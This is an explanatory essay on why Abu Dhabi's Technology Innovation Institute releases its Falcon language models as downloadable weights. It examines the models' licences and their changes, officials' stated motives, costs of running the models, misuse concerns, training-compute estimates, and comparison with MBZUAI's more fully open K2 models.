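# Why the UAE Says It Releases Falcon and Other Open-Weight AI Models

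## Who speaks for Falcon, and what was released

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre funded by the Abu Dhabi government, makes Falcon, a family of large language models. These programs write text by predicting it piece by piece. On 25 May 2023 TII opened its first large model, Falcon 40B, to researchers and businesses, as Reuters reported in *Abu Dhabi makes its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (2023). The Abu Dhabi Media Office wrote in its announcement that most large language models were then closed to commercial users. TII was giving away an expensive model, which had taken about three quarters as much computing to train as OpenAI's GPT-3.

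TII has released more Falcon models every year since. Officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the federation that includes Abu Dhabi, have given several reasons for letting people download the models: wider access to AI, the country's reputation, talent, a research community, sovereignty, and influence abroad.

### What a release hands over

The 40 in Falcon 40B stands for 40 billion parameters, also called weights. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them until the model's predictions fit the text it learns from. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware, owned or rented, can run the model without sending data to TII (self-hosting) or train it further on their own documents (fine-tuning). Visitors to a chat website can do neither, because the maker keeps the weights and can change or close the service at will. Releasing the weights is also nearly irreversible, because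 TII cannot recall copies that other people have saved.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence. Strictly speaking, an open-source model must also have a licence that lets anyone use, change and resell it for any purpose. Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that also grants patent rights, qualifies. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, so that outsiders can study how its makers built it and try to repeat the work. TII partly did this in 2023, when it published RefinedWeb, a dataset of web text, alongside the first Falcon models.

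UAE statements use these terms more loosely. TII writes on its website that it decided to "open source or open access" all its Falcon models, and in 2023 the two labels meant different things. Falcon 40B, released under Apache 2.0, was "open source". Falcon 180B was "open access", and its licence requires companies to get TII's consent before they sell shared access to it. The distinction did not last, and TII calls Falcon 3 open source in *Introducing the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon 3*, although that model comes under TII's own licence. When a UAE official says "open source", it is safest to read it as "open-weight" until one has checked the licence.

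### From the Abu Dhabi government to TII

Falcon belongs to Abu Dhabi, one of the UAE's seven emirates, which have their own governments alongside the federal one. TII describes itself as part of the Abu Dhabi government's Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), which funds and oversees it. TII dates from May 2020, according to the trade magazine Intelligent CIO Middle East, which gives ATRC's remit as technology research in Abu Dhabi. TII's own profile extends that remit to the whole UAE. Writing about Falcon often blurs the emirate and the country in this way, which makes it easy to mistake an Abu Dhabi project for a federal one.

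Language models are a small part of what TII does. In May 2024 it had more than 1,100 researchers in ten centres, working on subjects from cryptography to propulsion. The AI and Digital Science Research Center developed Falcon, and its team had already built NOOR, an Arabic model, in 2022. ATRC also has a commercial arm, VentureOne, and in November 2023 launched AI71, a company that sells products built on Falcon.

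Three other UAE institutions appear in the same news stories but are not in this chain: the office of the federal minister for AI; G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company; and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), the state-funded university behind the K2 models. G42 and MBZUAI are easier to confuse with TII because they also have an Arabic model. In *Falcon Arabic*, a 2025 report for the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, Combs writes that the two introduced Jais, an open-source Arabic and English model, with the American chip company Cerebras in 2023. Its successor, Jais 3, came from MBZUAI and Abu Dhabi's Inception42, as Arafa (2026) reported in *Talking your language*. Abu Dhabi therefore has more than one state-backed group building Arabic models, and what someone at G42 says about Jais is poor evidence of why TII released Falcon.

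### The speakers

Faisal Al Bannai, secretary-general of ATRC, has the most authority of anyone who regularly explains Falcon, since TII answers to his council. By May 2024 TII was also introducing him as adviser to the UAE president for strategic research and advanced technology. The president is also the ruler of Abu Dhabi, so Al Bannai's two posts link the emirate and the federation. Press reports use either title. When he announced Falcon Arabic in May 2025, Combs identified him as the president's adviser, while The New Arab's *UAE unveils new Arabic-language AI model, expands Falcon project* identified him as head of ATRC, and both quoted the same sentence from him.

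Omar Sultan Al Olama, the federal minister of state for AI since 2017, often speaks abroad for the UAE's AI policy as a whole. TII reports to ATRC, not to his office, and his post does not imply that he decides what TII publishes. His remarks are good evidence of how the federal government wants people to see Falcon, but weaker evidence of why TII released a particular model.

TII's main Falcon spokespeople changed in 2024. Ebtesam Almazrouei had the role in 2023, first as director of TII's AI Cross-Center Unit and by September as its executive director and acting chief researcher. Ray O. Johnson, TII's first chief executive, also spoke about Falcon. Najwa Aaraj succeeded Johnson on 21 May 2024, as TII announced in *Technology Innovation Institute Appoints New CEO* (2024). She came from outside the Falcon team, having been chief researcher of the institute's cryptography and robotics centres.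 Hakim Hacid, chief researcher of the AI and Digital Science Research Center, has been the main spokesperson on the research since 2024. Al Bannai, Aaraj and Hacid still held their posts in October 2026, when Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026) quoted them on the newest models.

### Which models people can download

Most of the releases are easy to check. The Abu Dhabi Media Office announced Falcon 40B together with its weights. TII named the licence of the next model in *Technology Innovation Institute Introduces World's Most Powerful Open LLM* (2023), and on its website it sets download terms for that model and for Falcon 2, Falcon Mamba and Falcon 3. The Falcon 2 licence is dated May 2024 and is based in part on Apache 2.0 (TII, 2024). Middle East AI News' *Falcon 3 LLM series gets first Arabic model* is the fullest account of the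 2025 models.

| Model | Announced | Parameters | Licence | Can anyone download the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | May 2023 | 40 billion | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | Falcon 180B TII License | Yes |
| Falcon 2 | May 2024 | 11 billion | Falcon 2 11B TII License 1.0 | Yes |
| Falcon Mamba | 2024 | 7 billion | TII Falcon-Mamba License 2.0 | Yes |
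| Falcon 3 | December 2024 | 1, 3, 7 and 10 billion | TII Falcon License 2.0 | Yes |
| Falcon-H1 | May 2025 | 0.5 to 34 billion | TII Falcon License | Yes |
| Falcon Arabic | May 2025 | 7 billion | None announced at launch | Not at launch |
| Falcon-H1 Arabic | January 2026 | 3, 7 and 34 billion | None announced at launch | Unconfirmed; open to use in TII's online playground |
| Falcon H1R | January 2026 | 7 billion | Falcon TII License | Yes |
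| Falcon-Emirati | October 2026 | 7 billion | None named in launch coverage | Unconfirmed; offered through Falcon Chat |

Only the first model in the table has a standard licence. TII wrote the other licences itself and does not name them consistently. On its *Falcon H1 7B Base* page at Hugging Face, the website where developers share models, TII calls the Falcon-H1 licence the "Falcon-LLM License". That page also has instructions for running the model on your own computer, which are better evidence of release than any label. TII gives similar commands for Falcon H1R, a small model it trained for step-by-step reasoning.

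It is less clear whether TII released the weights of its Arabic models. In its press release of 21 May 2025, carried by MEA Tech Watch, TII said that all Falcon models were open source and available on Hugging Face. Middle East AI News reported the same week that Falcon Arabic was "not currently available for download" and might come out later under a special licence. The news report is more believable, because TII's own technical post on Falcon Arabic offers a translation demo and a live playground but no link to the weights. TII may have added the weights since. By the summer of 2026, its Hugging Face account had a collection named Falcon-Arabic, which appears in the list beside TII's *Falcon Perception*. But TII had also put the model's test results on Hugging Face, so the collection may not contain the weights.

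Something similar happened with Falcon-H1 Arabic in January 2026. TII had not announced a licence at launch, according to Middle East AI News' *TII announces new Arabic AI model family*, and in its press release TII (2026) directed readers to the online playground. In *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026), on Hugging Face, TII called the models "available for use", which could describe either a chat page or a download. Falcon-Emirati, a version for the Emirati dialect built on Falcon-H1 Arabic, followed in October. Alsuwaidi (2026) introduced it on Hugging Face in *Falcon-Emirati*. Al Bayan reported that users could access it through Falcon Chat, TII's own service, but did not mention weights.

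TII still releases model weights. It published those of Falcon H1R in January 2026 and of Falcon Perception, a small model for images, that spring. How it launches a model seems to depend on the model's purpose. TII makes its general models downloadable on the day it announces them, but it has introduced its Arabic language models through a chat window. No TII official has explained the difference in the launch material for these models.

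### How much a statement is worth

Nearly everything known about TII's motives comes from state employees, in forms that vary in trustworthiness. The most common is the press release quotation, which reliably records the official line on a given day and gives the speaker's name and title. But it is written in advance to accompany good news, and nobody could ask a follow-up question. Almazrouei's statement in May 2023 that the release "exemplifies the profound scientific contributions of the UAE" shows how TII wanted to present itself, but very little about what its managers had discussed beforehand.

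Answers in an interview are worth more, since a reporter chose the question and could press the point. Even here one has to watch where the quotation marks fall. In 2026 Aaraj spoke to a trade publication for Computer Weekly's *UAE's TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models*. "Openness is central to building AI that delivers national and global value," she told it, and those are her words. A few lines on comes the argument that open release lets a community test a model and so makes it sturdier. That is a more specific reason and a more useful one, but it stands in the reporter's own prose, with no one's name on it. Aaraj may have made the point. The reporter may equally have supplied it. (A photo caption in the same article moves TII to Dubai.)

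A paraphrase attributed to a named person falls between a direct quotation and an unattributed statement. In January 2026, Hacid discussed Falcon H1R for *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI*, an article that TII keeps on its site. The reporter paraphrases him as saying that open release reflects TII's commitment to accessibility and collaboration. Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, explained the same release by TII's commitment to "AI transparency and collaboration", without attributing the phrase to anyone. The wording is so similar that both texts probably came from one press office, and they should not count as two independent sources.

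The official reasons may still be true, since governments often mean what they say in press releases. But where a statement can be compared with an action, as with the claim that all Falcon models were available on Hugging Face, the action is better evidence.

### Reasons to build and reasons to release

Many of the reasons officials give for Falcon are reasons to have a good model. Whether each one also supports letting the public download the model is a separate question.

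We can test whether a stated reason supports releasing the weights, or only building the model, by imagining that TII had trained the same model but kept the weights and sold access through a website, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. If the promised benefit would still arrive, the reason is only a reason to build. TII could also share the weights under contract with chosen ministries, hospitals or firms. Hacid argued in 2025 that very small models make AI possible on devices "where privacy, efficiency, and low latency are critical". For that, the weights have to leave TII's computers, but they don't have to be available to everybody.

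Some of the stated reasons for releasing Falcon depend entirely on making its weights available. In May 2023 the Abu Dhabi Media Office pointed out that developers prefer models whose weights they can get, because they can fine-tune them more fully. Other reasons depend only partly on the release. The same announcement offered computing power for the best research proposals, and Johnson's quotation in it is all about that offer. TII could have made the offer to people who used Falcon through a website, though they would have had less freedom to rework the model.

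Some reasons do not depend on release. Aaraj told Computer Weekly that Falcon's results support a vision of the UAE as a driver of research breakthroughs and not just a consumer of technology, but a closed model with the same scores would support that vision too. Al Bannai's case for Falcon-Emirati in October 2026 is the clearest example, because it would be just as true if TII never released the weights. He said in Arabic that having these capabilities in the UAE gives the country real freedom to keep developing them and to set its own priorities.

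## The argument that AI should be open to everyone

Since the first release, TII's leaders have said they give Falcon away so that more people can use AI. Readers can test this claim against the licences, which set out who may do what with each model.

### From helping a community to a universal right

On the day TII opened Falcon 40B, Al Bannai told Reuters, "We wanted to contribute to the community, to accelerate the use of AI." In *Abu Dhabi's TII makes large language model Falcon open source*, Warner quoted him as saying, "We are disrupting LLM access." Al Bannai added that researchers and entrepreneurs would come up with the most innovative uses. A few days later, when TII stopped charging companies for the model, Almazrouei said, "Waiving Falcon 40B royalties promotes inclusive tech advancements for a cohesive society."

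At the launch of Falcon 180B in September 2023, Al Bannai turned to an argument about power, saying that people's privacy and AI's potential impact on humanity "should not be controlled by a select few", according to TII's press release. By 2025 the argument had become a moral one. Hacid called access to AI "a right for everyone and not a privilege of only a few" in Rest of World's *The UAE is giving away its advanced AI*.

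Together, the statements form one argument. A few companies control the most capable AI and decide who may use it and at what price. Free weights remove the price and the need for permission, so more people use AI and benefit from it.

No single speaker makes the whole case. Al Bannai raised the concern about concentrated control as a general principle, without naming a company or giving a figure. The Rest of World reporter added that ChatGPT and Gemini remain proprietary and that prices run from $20 a month to thousands for businesses. Almazrouei supported the point about price, and TII had just acted on it. The Rest of World article also cites a McKinsey survey from April 2025 in which 60% of organisations said open-source AI cost less to implement than proprietary tools. The survey is some evidence about open models in general, but not about Falcon.

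The last step of the argument, that free weights lead to wider benefit, is mostly assertion. TII said in September 2023 that more than 12 million developers had adopted and deployed the first Falcon release, but it did not explain how it had counted them or what they had built.

Hacid's claim is the most ambitious, and it goes beyond anything TII has promised. In his next sentence he called the open-source approach "a strategic differentiator". That is a competitive reason, and it holds only while few others give models away, even though a universal right would be better served if every developer did. The article also reports that TII remains committed to keeping Falcon free, but TII could do that through a chat website without releasing the weights.

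### The royalty that lasted six days

Falcon 40B now carries an Apache 2.0 licence, but TII (2023) first released it under a licence of its own. That licence required anyone who expected to earn revenue from the model to apply to TII for permission. Companies that received permission would owe a royalty on revenue from Falcon above $1 million a year, at 10% unless TII set a different rate. A company earning $3 million a year from Falcon would have owed $200,000 at that rate. Companies earning $1 million or less would have owed no royalty but still needed permission.

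TII also counted any model trained on Falcon's outputs as a derivative work, so the royalty could have applied to models that contained none of Falcon's weights. Non-commercial users who shared a modified version had to publish its source, which TII defined to include training data. TII exempted Falcon itself from this requirement.

TII warned in the licence's introduction that the terms differed from other "open source" licences and involved royalties. According to Reuters, ATRC simply announced the model as open source for research and commercial use.

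TII dropped the 10% royalty on Falcon 40B on 31 May 2023, six days after the launch. TII's *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023) gives the reason as "global demand for inclusive access to AI" but does not say who had demanded it. *Falcon Ascends*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, also records the fee and its quick removal.

The reversal supports the access argument, because TII gave up a claim on future income. But a week earlier, TII had planned to charge successful companies. It may have dropped the royalty on principle, or because a royalty would have put off the developers whose adoption it wanted.

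### A start-up and Falcon 180B

Three months later TII partly reversed course with its licence for Falcon 180B. It described the terms as "based upon Apache 2.0", and much of the text does come from Apache 2.0, including a permanent and irrevocable copyright licence. But TII added an acceptable use policy, a required credit line and a clause on "Hosting Use".

Suppose a start-up fine-tunes Falcon 180B and builds it into a tutoring app. The licence does not count a finished product as Hosting Use if the model works in the background, so the start-up can charge customers without paying TII. Whenever it publicly discusses its version of the model, it must say that the model is "built using Falcon LLM technology from the Technology Innovation Institute". It must also follow TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which forbids breaking the law, exploiting or harming minors and other living beings,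 spreading verifiably false information to harm people, and defaming or harassing them.

The start-up has no computers large enough to run the model, so it rents machines from a cloud company. Renting them does not change its position under the licence, because Hosting Use depends on what the start-up offers to others, and so far it offers only an app.

Then some other education companies ask to send their own prompts straight to the start-up's model and pay per request. Offering this shared service through an API (a connection that lets one program use another) counts as Hosting Use, even though the model is the start-up's own fine-tuned version. The start-up must write to TII for permission and accept a separate licence. TII does not commit to a price, a deadline or any grounds for refusal, and its promise of free use does not cover hosting, so the start-up may have to pay.

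In Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023), Tarkowski concluded that the use policy and the hosting clause each put the licence outside the accepted definition of open source. He had some sympathy for use policies as a way to manage risk, but he called the hosting clause anti-competitive. TII had trained Falcon 180B on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon offered the model to its own customers, apparently unaffected by the clause. Tarkowski suggested that the clause could strengthen Amazon's position, but noted that the terms of the partnership were not public. If he was right, the licence favoured one of the largest companies in computing, which is hard to reconcile with Al Bannai's remark about a select few. TII could answer that the clause stopped other large cloud companies from reselling a model that Abu Dhabi had paid for.

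Official descriptions left all this out. The Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement called Falcon 180B "open-source and royalty-free". The model is royalty-free for the tutoring app but not necessarily for the shared service, and it is not open-source in the strict sense.

### How open the later models are

TII removed the hosting clause with Falcon 2 in May 2024 and has left it out of the later licences on its website. Under those terms, the start-up could sell shared access without asking for permission.

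| Licence | Royalty | Use that needs TII's consent | Use policy | Compulsory credit line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TII Falcon LLM License, May 2023 (first licence of Falcon 40B) | 10% of yearly revenue above $1 million, by default | Any commercial use | No | Yes |
| Apache 2.0 (Falcon 40B since 31 May 2023) | None | None | No | No |
| Falcon 180B, September 2023 | None, except possibly for hosting | Offering shared access | Yes | Yes |
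| Falcon 2, May 2024 | None | None | Yes | Yes |
| Falcon Mamba, August 2024 | None | None | Yes | Yes |
| TII Falcon License, December 2024 | None | None | Yes | Yes |

TII has barely changed the policy. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024), written for Falcon 3, has the same four prohibitions as the one for Falcon 180B.

The press claim that Falcon carries no commercial restrictions is only partly right. Rest of World wrote that Meta's Llama 3 has commercial restrictions "that Falcon completely eliminates". This fairly describes the licences TII was attaching to new models by 2025, but not the licence for Falcon 180B. The article's broader phrase, "without fees or restrictions", does not fit any of TII's own licences, and the same article later mentions the credit requirement and the ethical and legal conditions. Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi's TII Launches Arabic Version of Its Falcon LLM* described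 the TII Falcon License as "an Apache 2.0-based license", which does not show what TII changed.

The European Open Source AI Index's *Falcon* entry of September 2025 assesses the largest Falcon-H1 model more strictly. The reviewers found the weights freely available and the model well documented, but they found no training code and only a small sample of the training data, and they judged the licence "not an open license". Their assessment of the data relies on a description of the first Falcon models, so it may be out of date for Falcon-H1. Even so, Falcon-H1 is open-weight but not fully open, unlike the K2 models, whose makers published data and code in September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026).

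The missing code does little to weaken the argument for access, because a school or small company wants to use a model and has no plans to rebuild it.

TII may have returned to a standard licence for its 2026 image model. AcademicJobs' *UAE's TII Unveils Falcon Perception* reports that TII released the model under Apache 2.0, but a jobs website is weak evidence for a licence.

### The cost of running a free model

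Someone who downloads a model still needs a computer with enough memory to hold it. Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so Falcon 180B takes up about 360 gigabytes before it processes any text. On the model's download page, *Falcon-180B*, TII warns that the usual software can't easily handle a model this large. According to TII's *Falcon-7B*, the smallest model for general use in the 2023 family needs at least 16 gigabytes of memory to run quickly, which a good laptop has.

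Most people would therefore have to rent machines to run the biggest models. Open Future pointed to critics of "open" AI who argue that a handful of companies own most of the computing power, so free models mainly bring those companies new customers. Users may end up depending on the companies that rent out computers instead of the companies that make models.

TII's first answer was to offer free computing power for the best proposals when it launched Falcon 40B. Warner reported Almazrouei's view that such resources typically cost too much for developers. AI71 later made a similar offer, which TII advertised on the Falcon website. These grants go only to applicants whom Abu Dhabi's own organisations choose, so they do not give everyone access.

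Small models are a better answer. When TII introduced Falcon 3, it acknowledged that advanced models often need "robust infrastructure, limiting their reach", and it released the model in four sizes that can run on light equipment, including laptops. It also published quantized versions, which store each weight less precisely to save memory. Using four bits per weight shrinks the largest Falcon 3 model from about 20 gigabytes to 5, though quantization usually reduces quality somewhat.

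Hacid gave the same reason for Falcon H1R in January 2026, saying that TII had chosen efficiency over scale to make advanced reasoning more accessible. TII says the model can work through a problem in several ways and drop low-confidence attempts, which saves computing and improves accuracy. The Decoder reported that it scored 49.5% across four benchmarks, against 46.2% for Qwen3 32B, a model more than four times its size. The Decoder added that such scores are only a loose guide to real-world performance, especially for small models.

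This part of the access argument is strong. A student can run Falcon 3 on a laptop without paying or asking anyone, which was never true of Falcon 180B. But the small models do less to address Al Bannai's original worry, because a free model on a laptop does not change who controls the most powerful systems. None of the main language models that TII has released since 2023 has more than 34 billion parameters.

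### Misuse, and what TII can still control

The main objection to open weights is that bad actors get them too. Warner reported in May 2023 that Google and OpenAI kept their models closed out of concern that people could manipulate them to spread misinformation or other dangerous content. Both companies also sell access, so they had a commercial reason to keep the weights private. The objection is still serious, because a company that runs its own model can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. TII can't do any of this with a copy on someone else's machine.

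Al Bannai did not answer the point directly in 2023. When Reuters asked him about privacy, he said that because users run Falcon themselves, "we don't have access to the data going into these platforms". That reassures honest users, but it also means that TII cannot see misuse. In September, The National's *Abu Dhabi's TII launches Falcon 180B model to boost generative AI development* included both the worry about misuse and his statement on the new model, in which he conceded that "we may not have all the answers".

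Hacid has since given a fuller reply in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How the UAE Is Building a Different Model of AI Power*. He said that "in practice, transparency often strengthens safety" because people around the world can test, criticise and improve an open model. The article adds that wider scrutiny helps identify risks faster.

This is a good reply about accidental faults. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, a thousand outside testers will probably find the problem sooner than one laboratory, and TII can correct it in the next release. Outsiders could examine the model more thoroughly if they also had the training code and all the data. The reply is weaker against deliberate misuse. Someone who wants a propaganda tool has no reason to report a weakness, and can fine-tune the model to undo any safety training TII gave it. A corrected release also doesn't fix the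 copies that people have already saved.

Hacid told Rest of World that TII keeps the right to update its terms or add other measures if safety problems appear. The licences partly support this. TII cannot revoke the copyright licence it has granted, but users must always obey the latest version of the acceptable use policy, and TII tells them to check its website for changes. TII can therefore tighten the rules for people who downloaded a model years ago, except for those using Falcon 40B under Apache 2.0. A new rule could forbid something an honest company's product already does, but TII could not enforce it against a propagandist who ignored it until it discovered the violation.

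The same article reports that TII is building tools to observe how people use Falcon and to prevent misuse, but does not explain how they would work. On a downloaded model, such tools would have to report back to TII, which would undo the privacy that Al Bannai had promised, and users could avoid them by running the weights in other software. The tools make more sense on TII's own services. The November 2025 terms for its Falcon mobile app allow TII to suspend users without notice and, subject to their privacy settings, to use what they type to improve its models. The terms also forbid users to exploit the app commercially.

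TII keeps more control when it offers a model only through its own service. Al Bayan reported that Hacid said Falcon-Emirati and the two other models launched with it in October 2026 would let developers and researchers build applications around the Emirati dialect. But unless TII also releases Falcon-Emirati's weights, they will be able to build only what TII's chat service allows with that model.

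## Reputation, talent and a research community

The access argument is about what other people gain from Falcon. In early 2024, Al Bannai gave TIME magazine the most candid account by any official of what Abu Dhabi itself hoped to gain. In the magazine's March article, Perrigo reported that Al Bannai chose to put the model online for free, reasoning that if it was as good as the team believed, the lift to the country's reputation would be all the return the government needed.

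That reasoning is Perrigo's paraphrase. In the quotations, Al Bannai says only that before Falcon "we were not on the map" and that "with 25 people, we did that." Talent was first mentioned six months later in TIME's *Faisal Al Bannai* (2024), a short profile by another reporter, Harry Booth. Booth wrote, also in paraphrase, that Al Bannai expected the release to bolster the UAE's credibility and attract talent. The only quotation he gives on the subject, "how many people would refer to UAE on the map of AI?", dates from February 2024, so both articles probably draw on the same interview.

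The motive predates the interview, which took place after Falcon had succeeded and so could reflect hindsight. When TII opened Falcon 40B in May 2023, the Abu Dhabi Media Office predicted that the model would "boost the UAE's credentials as a mainstream AI player". TII usually uses loftier language. *H.E. Faisal Al Bannai Named Among TIME’s 100 Most Influential AI Leaders* (2024), TII's press release about Booth's profile, says the honour reflects the UAE's commitment to AI as "a force for global good".

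### Why the reputation depended on release

Releasing a model's weights lets anyone with the hardware check a government's claims about its quality, which outsiders would otherwise have little reason to believe. Hugging Face did so for its leaderboard of open models by running every entry through the same tests. The Decoder (2023) reported in September that Falcon 180B was just ahead of Meta's Llama 2 in that ranking. Falcon 40B had already beaten Meta's earlier LLaMA on the four tests Hugging Face tracked, according to *Falcon Ascends*.

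Philipp Schmid, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Perrigo that the UAE had not been well known for training models, but that about a day after the release "we knew that they can train models". Hugging Face hosts open models and benefits when they attract attention. Still, Schmid was describing a change in his own opinion, and it was the change Al Bannai had hoped for.

A company can also earn a reputation without releasing its model's weights. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights private, and outsiders judged the model by paying to use it. But OpenAI already had an audience, while TII, an unknown laboratory in Abu Dhabi, first had to persuade people to try its model. Offering the model as a free download made that easier. It also meant that outsiders would soon notice if TII had exaggerated, so Al Bannai's plan depended on the model being good.

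Few people could test the largest model themselves, so most had to rely on Hugging Face's result, which was still better than relying on TII's. TII's technical paper, *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli et al., 2023), states that Falcon 180B typically needs dedicated equipment, such as a server with eight of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte A100 chips.

### Checking the computing claims

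Perrigo reported that an international team of 25 computer scientists built the model, and that training it took 4,000 chips and several million dollars. TII and the Abu Dhabi government also compared the computing behind Falcon with that behind its rivals, and a standard rule of thumb makes those comparisons easy to check:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct it.

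| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.78 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ |

By calculation, training Falcon 40B took 76% as much compute as training GPT-3; the official figure was 75%. Training Falcon 180B took 4.5 times as much as training Llama 2 70B, which TII's supporters rounded down to four.

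The totals in TII's paper agree with these estimates to within 1%, but TII may have used the same rule. The chips' running time is a better check. Middle East AI News' *TII announces Falcon 180B LLM* gives about 7 million chip-hours on 4,096 chips, or roughly 71 days. Each chip would have had to work at just under half its rated top speed to do 3.78 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, which is normal for a well-run training job.

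The price is harder to confirm. Seven million chip-hours would cost $7 million at a dollar an hour and $14 million at two dollars. So the "several million" figure either reflects a cheap deal with Amazon, whose terms were not public, or excludes some costs.

The numbers hold up, but they are less impressive than the publicity suggested. GPT-3 dated from 2020. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they were trained on, so any laboratory that trained a smaller model on more text could expect to beat GPT-3 with less computing. Falcon 180B needed more than four times as much computing as Llama 2 70B to score slightly higher. Falcon's team of 25 had shown that it could run a very large training job well, which few teams had done, but the model's narrow lead owed a good deal to the size of the team's budget.

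Such a lead also doesn't last. In February 2024, Middle East AI News' *Could Falcon become the Linux of AI?* observed that top Hugging Face rankings "come and go" and that staying near the top takes long-term investment. If the government releases models to build its reputation, it has to keep spending to maintain that reputation.

### Money for a community

A research community might make the benefit of releasing Falcon last longer. The hope is that outsiders with the weights will adapt the models, publish what they learn and build products on them, giving people a reason to keep using Falcon after a better model appears.

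TII's effort to build a research community began with the call for proposals that accompanied Falcon 40B, which invited ideas in fields such as engineering, healthcare, sustainability and coding. The Abu Dhabi Media Office described the computing power on offer as an "investment" and said that VentureOne, ATRC's commercial arm, would help turn the most innovative solutions into products, so the call was partly a search for businesses. The call did not state how much computing power was available.

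TII made a much larger promise in *UAE’s Technology Innovation Institute Launches ‘Falcon Foundation’* (13 February 2024), committing US$300 million as a founding member of the new non-profit. The foundation would fund open-source projects, provide computing for further work on Falcon, appoint professors as ambassadors and let contributors share in decisions. If Falcon 180B cost about $7 million to train, the pledge would pay for some forty such runs.

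Middle East AI News compared the plan to the Linux Foundation, which supports the free operating system Linux. The comparison helps show how the planned foundation might offer nervous corporate customers stable rules and some assurance that the software will not disappear. It works less well for research, because programmers around the world improve one shared copy of Linux, while people who fine-tune Falcon improve their own copies. TII can't simply merge those changes into its next model, which it trains from scratch.

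No grant, budget or project of the foundation's own has turned up in public reports since its launch. The start-up news site Wamda's page for the foundation lists a single story, its own *UAE launches $300 million Falcon Foundation to develop open-source AI* (2024). Two years after the launch, Fast Company ME's *The UAE’s big bet on openness is paying off* still mentioned the $300 million only as a pledge, although the article was about results and TII itself reposted it. The money may have gone into TII's own work on Falcon, which the foundation's stated purpose would allow. As of 2026, the coverage does not explain who governs Falcon or how developers can apply for support.

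Hacid told Analytics India Magazine in 2024 that "you need a lot of funding to sustain open source," and that TII believed not everyone would manage it. He gave the example of the French company Mistral, which he said had started with open source and then stopped. It was a poor example, since the same article noted that Mistral had just released another large model, Mixtral 8x22B. His general point is still sound, because a company has to earn back what it spends on a free model, while a government can decide that prestige is enough.

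Hacid said TII could keep going because its leaders believe in the strategy. Outsiders who build on Falcon therefore depend on those leaders not changing their minds. A working foundation with its own money would have reduced that risk.

### MBZUAI's case for opening everything

MBZUAI makes a separate argument that supports releasing much more than weights. "Open source applies pressure on closed systems," its president, Eric Xing, told Fortune for *What Eric Xing’s Abu Dhabi project says about the next phase* (Goldman, 2025). He added that without it fewer people could build with these technologies or even understand them. Goldman paraphrases him as also citing global talent, scientific progress and the UAE's credibility as a hub for responsible AI. Much of this matches what TIME reported from Al Bannai, but helping people understand the technology is a different kind of reason, because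 weights alone do not provide that understanding.

With only the weights, a researcher can measure what a finished model does. Training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training, help explain why. The data may turn out to contain the answers to a test, and checkpoints let a researcher see when an ability appeared. In 2023, TII published 600 billion tokens of RefinedWeb, its 5-trillion-token training dataset.

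The K2 family has gradually moved towards full openness. MBZUAI and G42 launched K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, in 2025. K2 Think V2, which has 70 billion parameters, followed in January 2026. According to Fast Company ME, MBZUAI published V2's pre-training data and checkpoints along with its weights.

The Institute of Foundation Models, which MBZUAI had set up the year before, released K2 Horizon on 3 September 2026 as six models, the smallest for devices such as watches and the largest with 375 billion parameters. Xing told Reuters, in the story carried by The Express Tribune, that he wanted to set "a reference point for what a truly open model release can look like" and to show policymakers and regulators that a model can be both open and competitive.

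Reuters listed training data among the things released that day. Cornelißen (2026) checked the release the next day for *K2 Horizon*, an article on the German site KIberblick. He found that the weights were all available under Apache 2.0, but the datasets linked from the download pages were not publicly accessible. The page for the largest model listed its checkpoints, data and training code as coming later.

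The institute has since delivered most of it. The technical paper *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) links to 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs and 17 collections of code. The models and about three quarters of the data, by size, are under Apache 2.0. The rest, the main web dataset, has a Creative Commons licence that requires only credit. For the later stages of training, the institute released the programs that generate the data instead of the data itself, so repeating those stages would take extra work.

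Four of the six MBZUAI models were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe. A researcher can therefore compare the 3.7-billion-parameter model with the 32-billion one and be fairly sure that any difference comes from size and not from training data. Nobody outside TII can make that comparison on Falcon-H1 with the same confidence, because TII has published only a small sample of its data. If the aim is a research community in the narrow sense of people who study how models come to work as they do, MBZUAI's releases serve it better than TII's.

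### Downloads and rankings

TII does not explain its figure of 12 million developers, and other counts are also doubtful. In February 2024 Middle East AI News wrote, without giving a source, that "millions of developers" had downloaded Falcon. LabIndex, an online directory of AI laboratories, puts total downloads at more than 45 million, also without a source.

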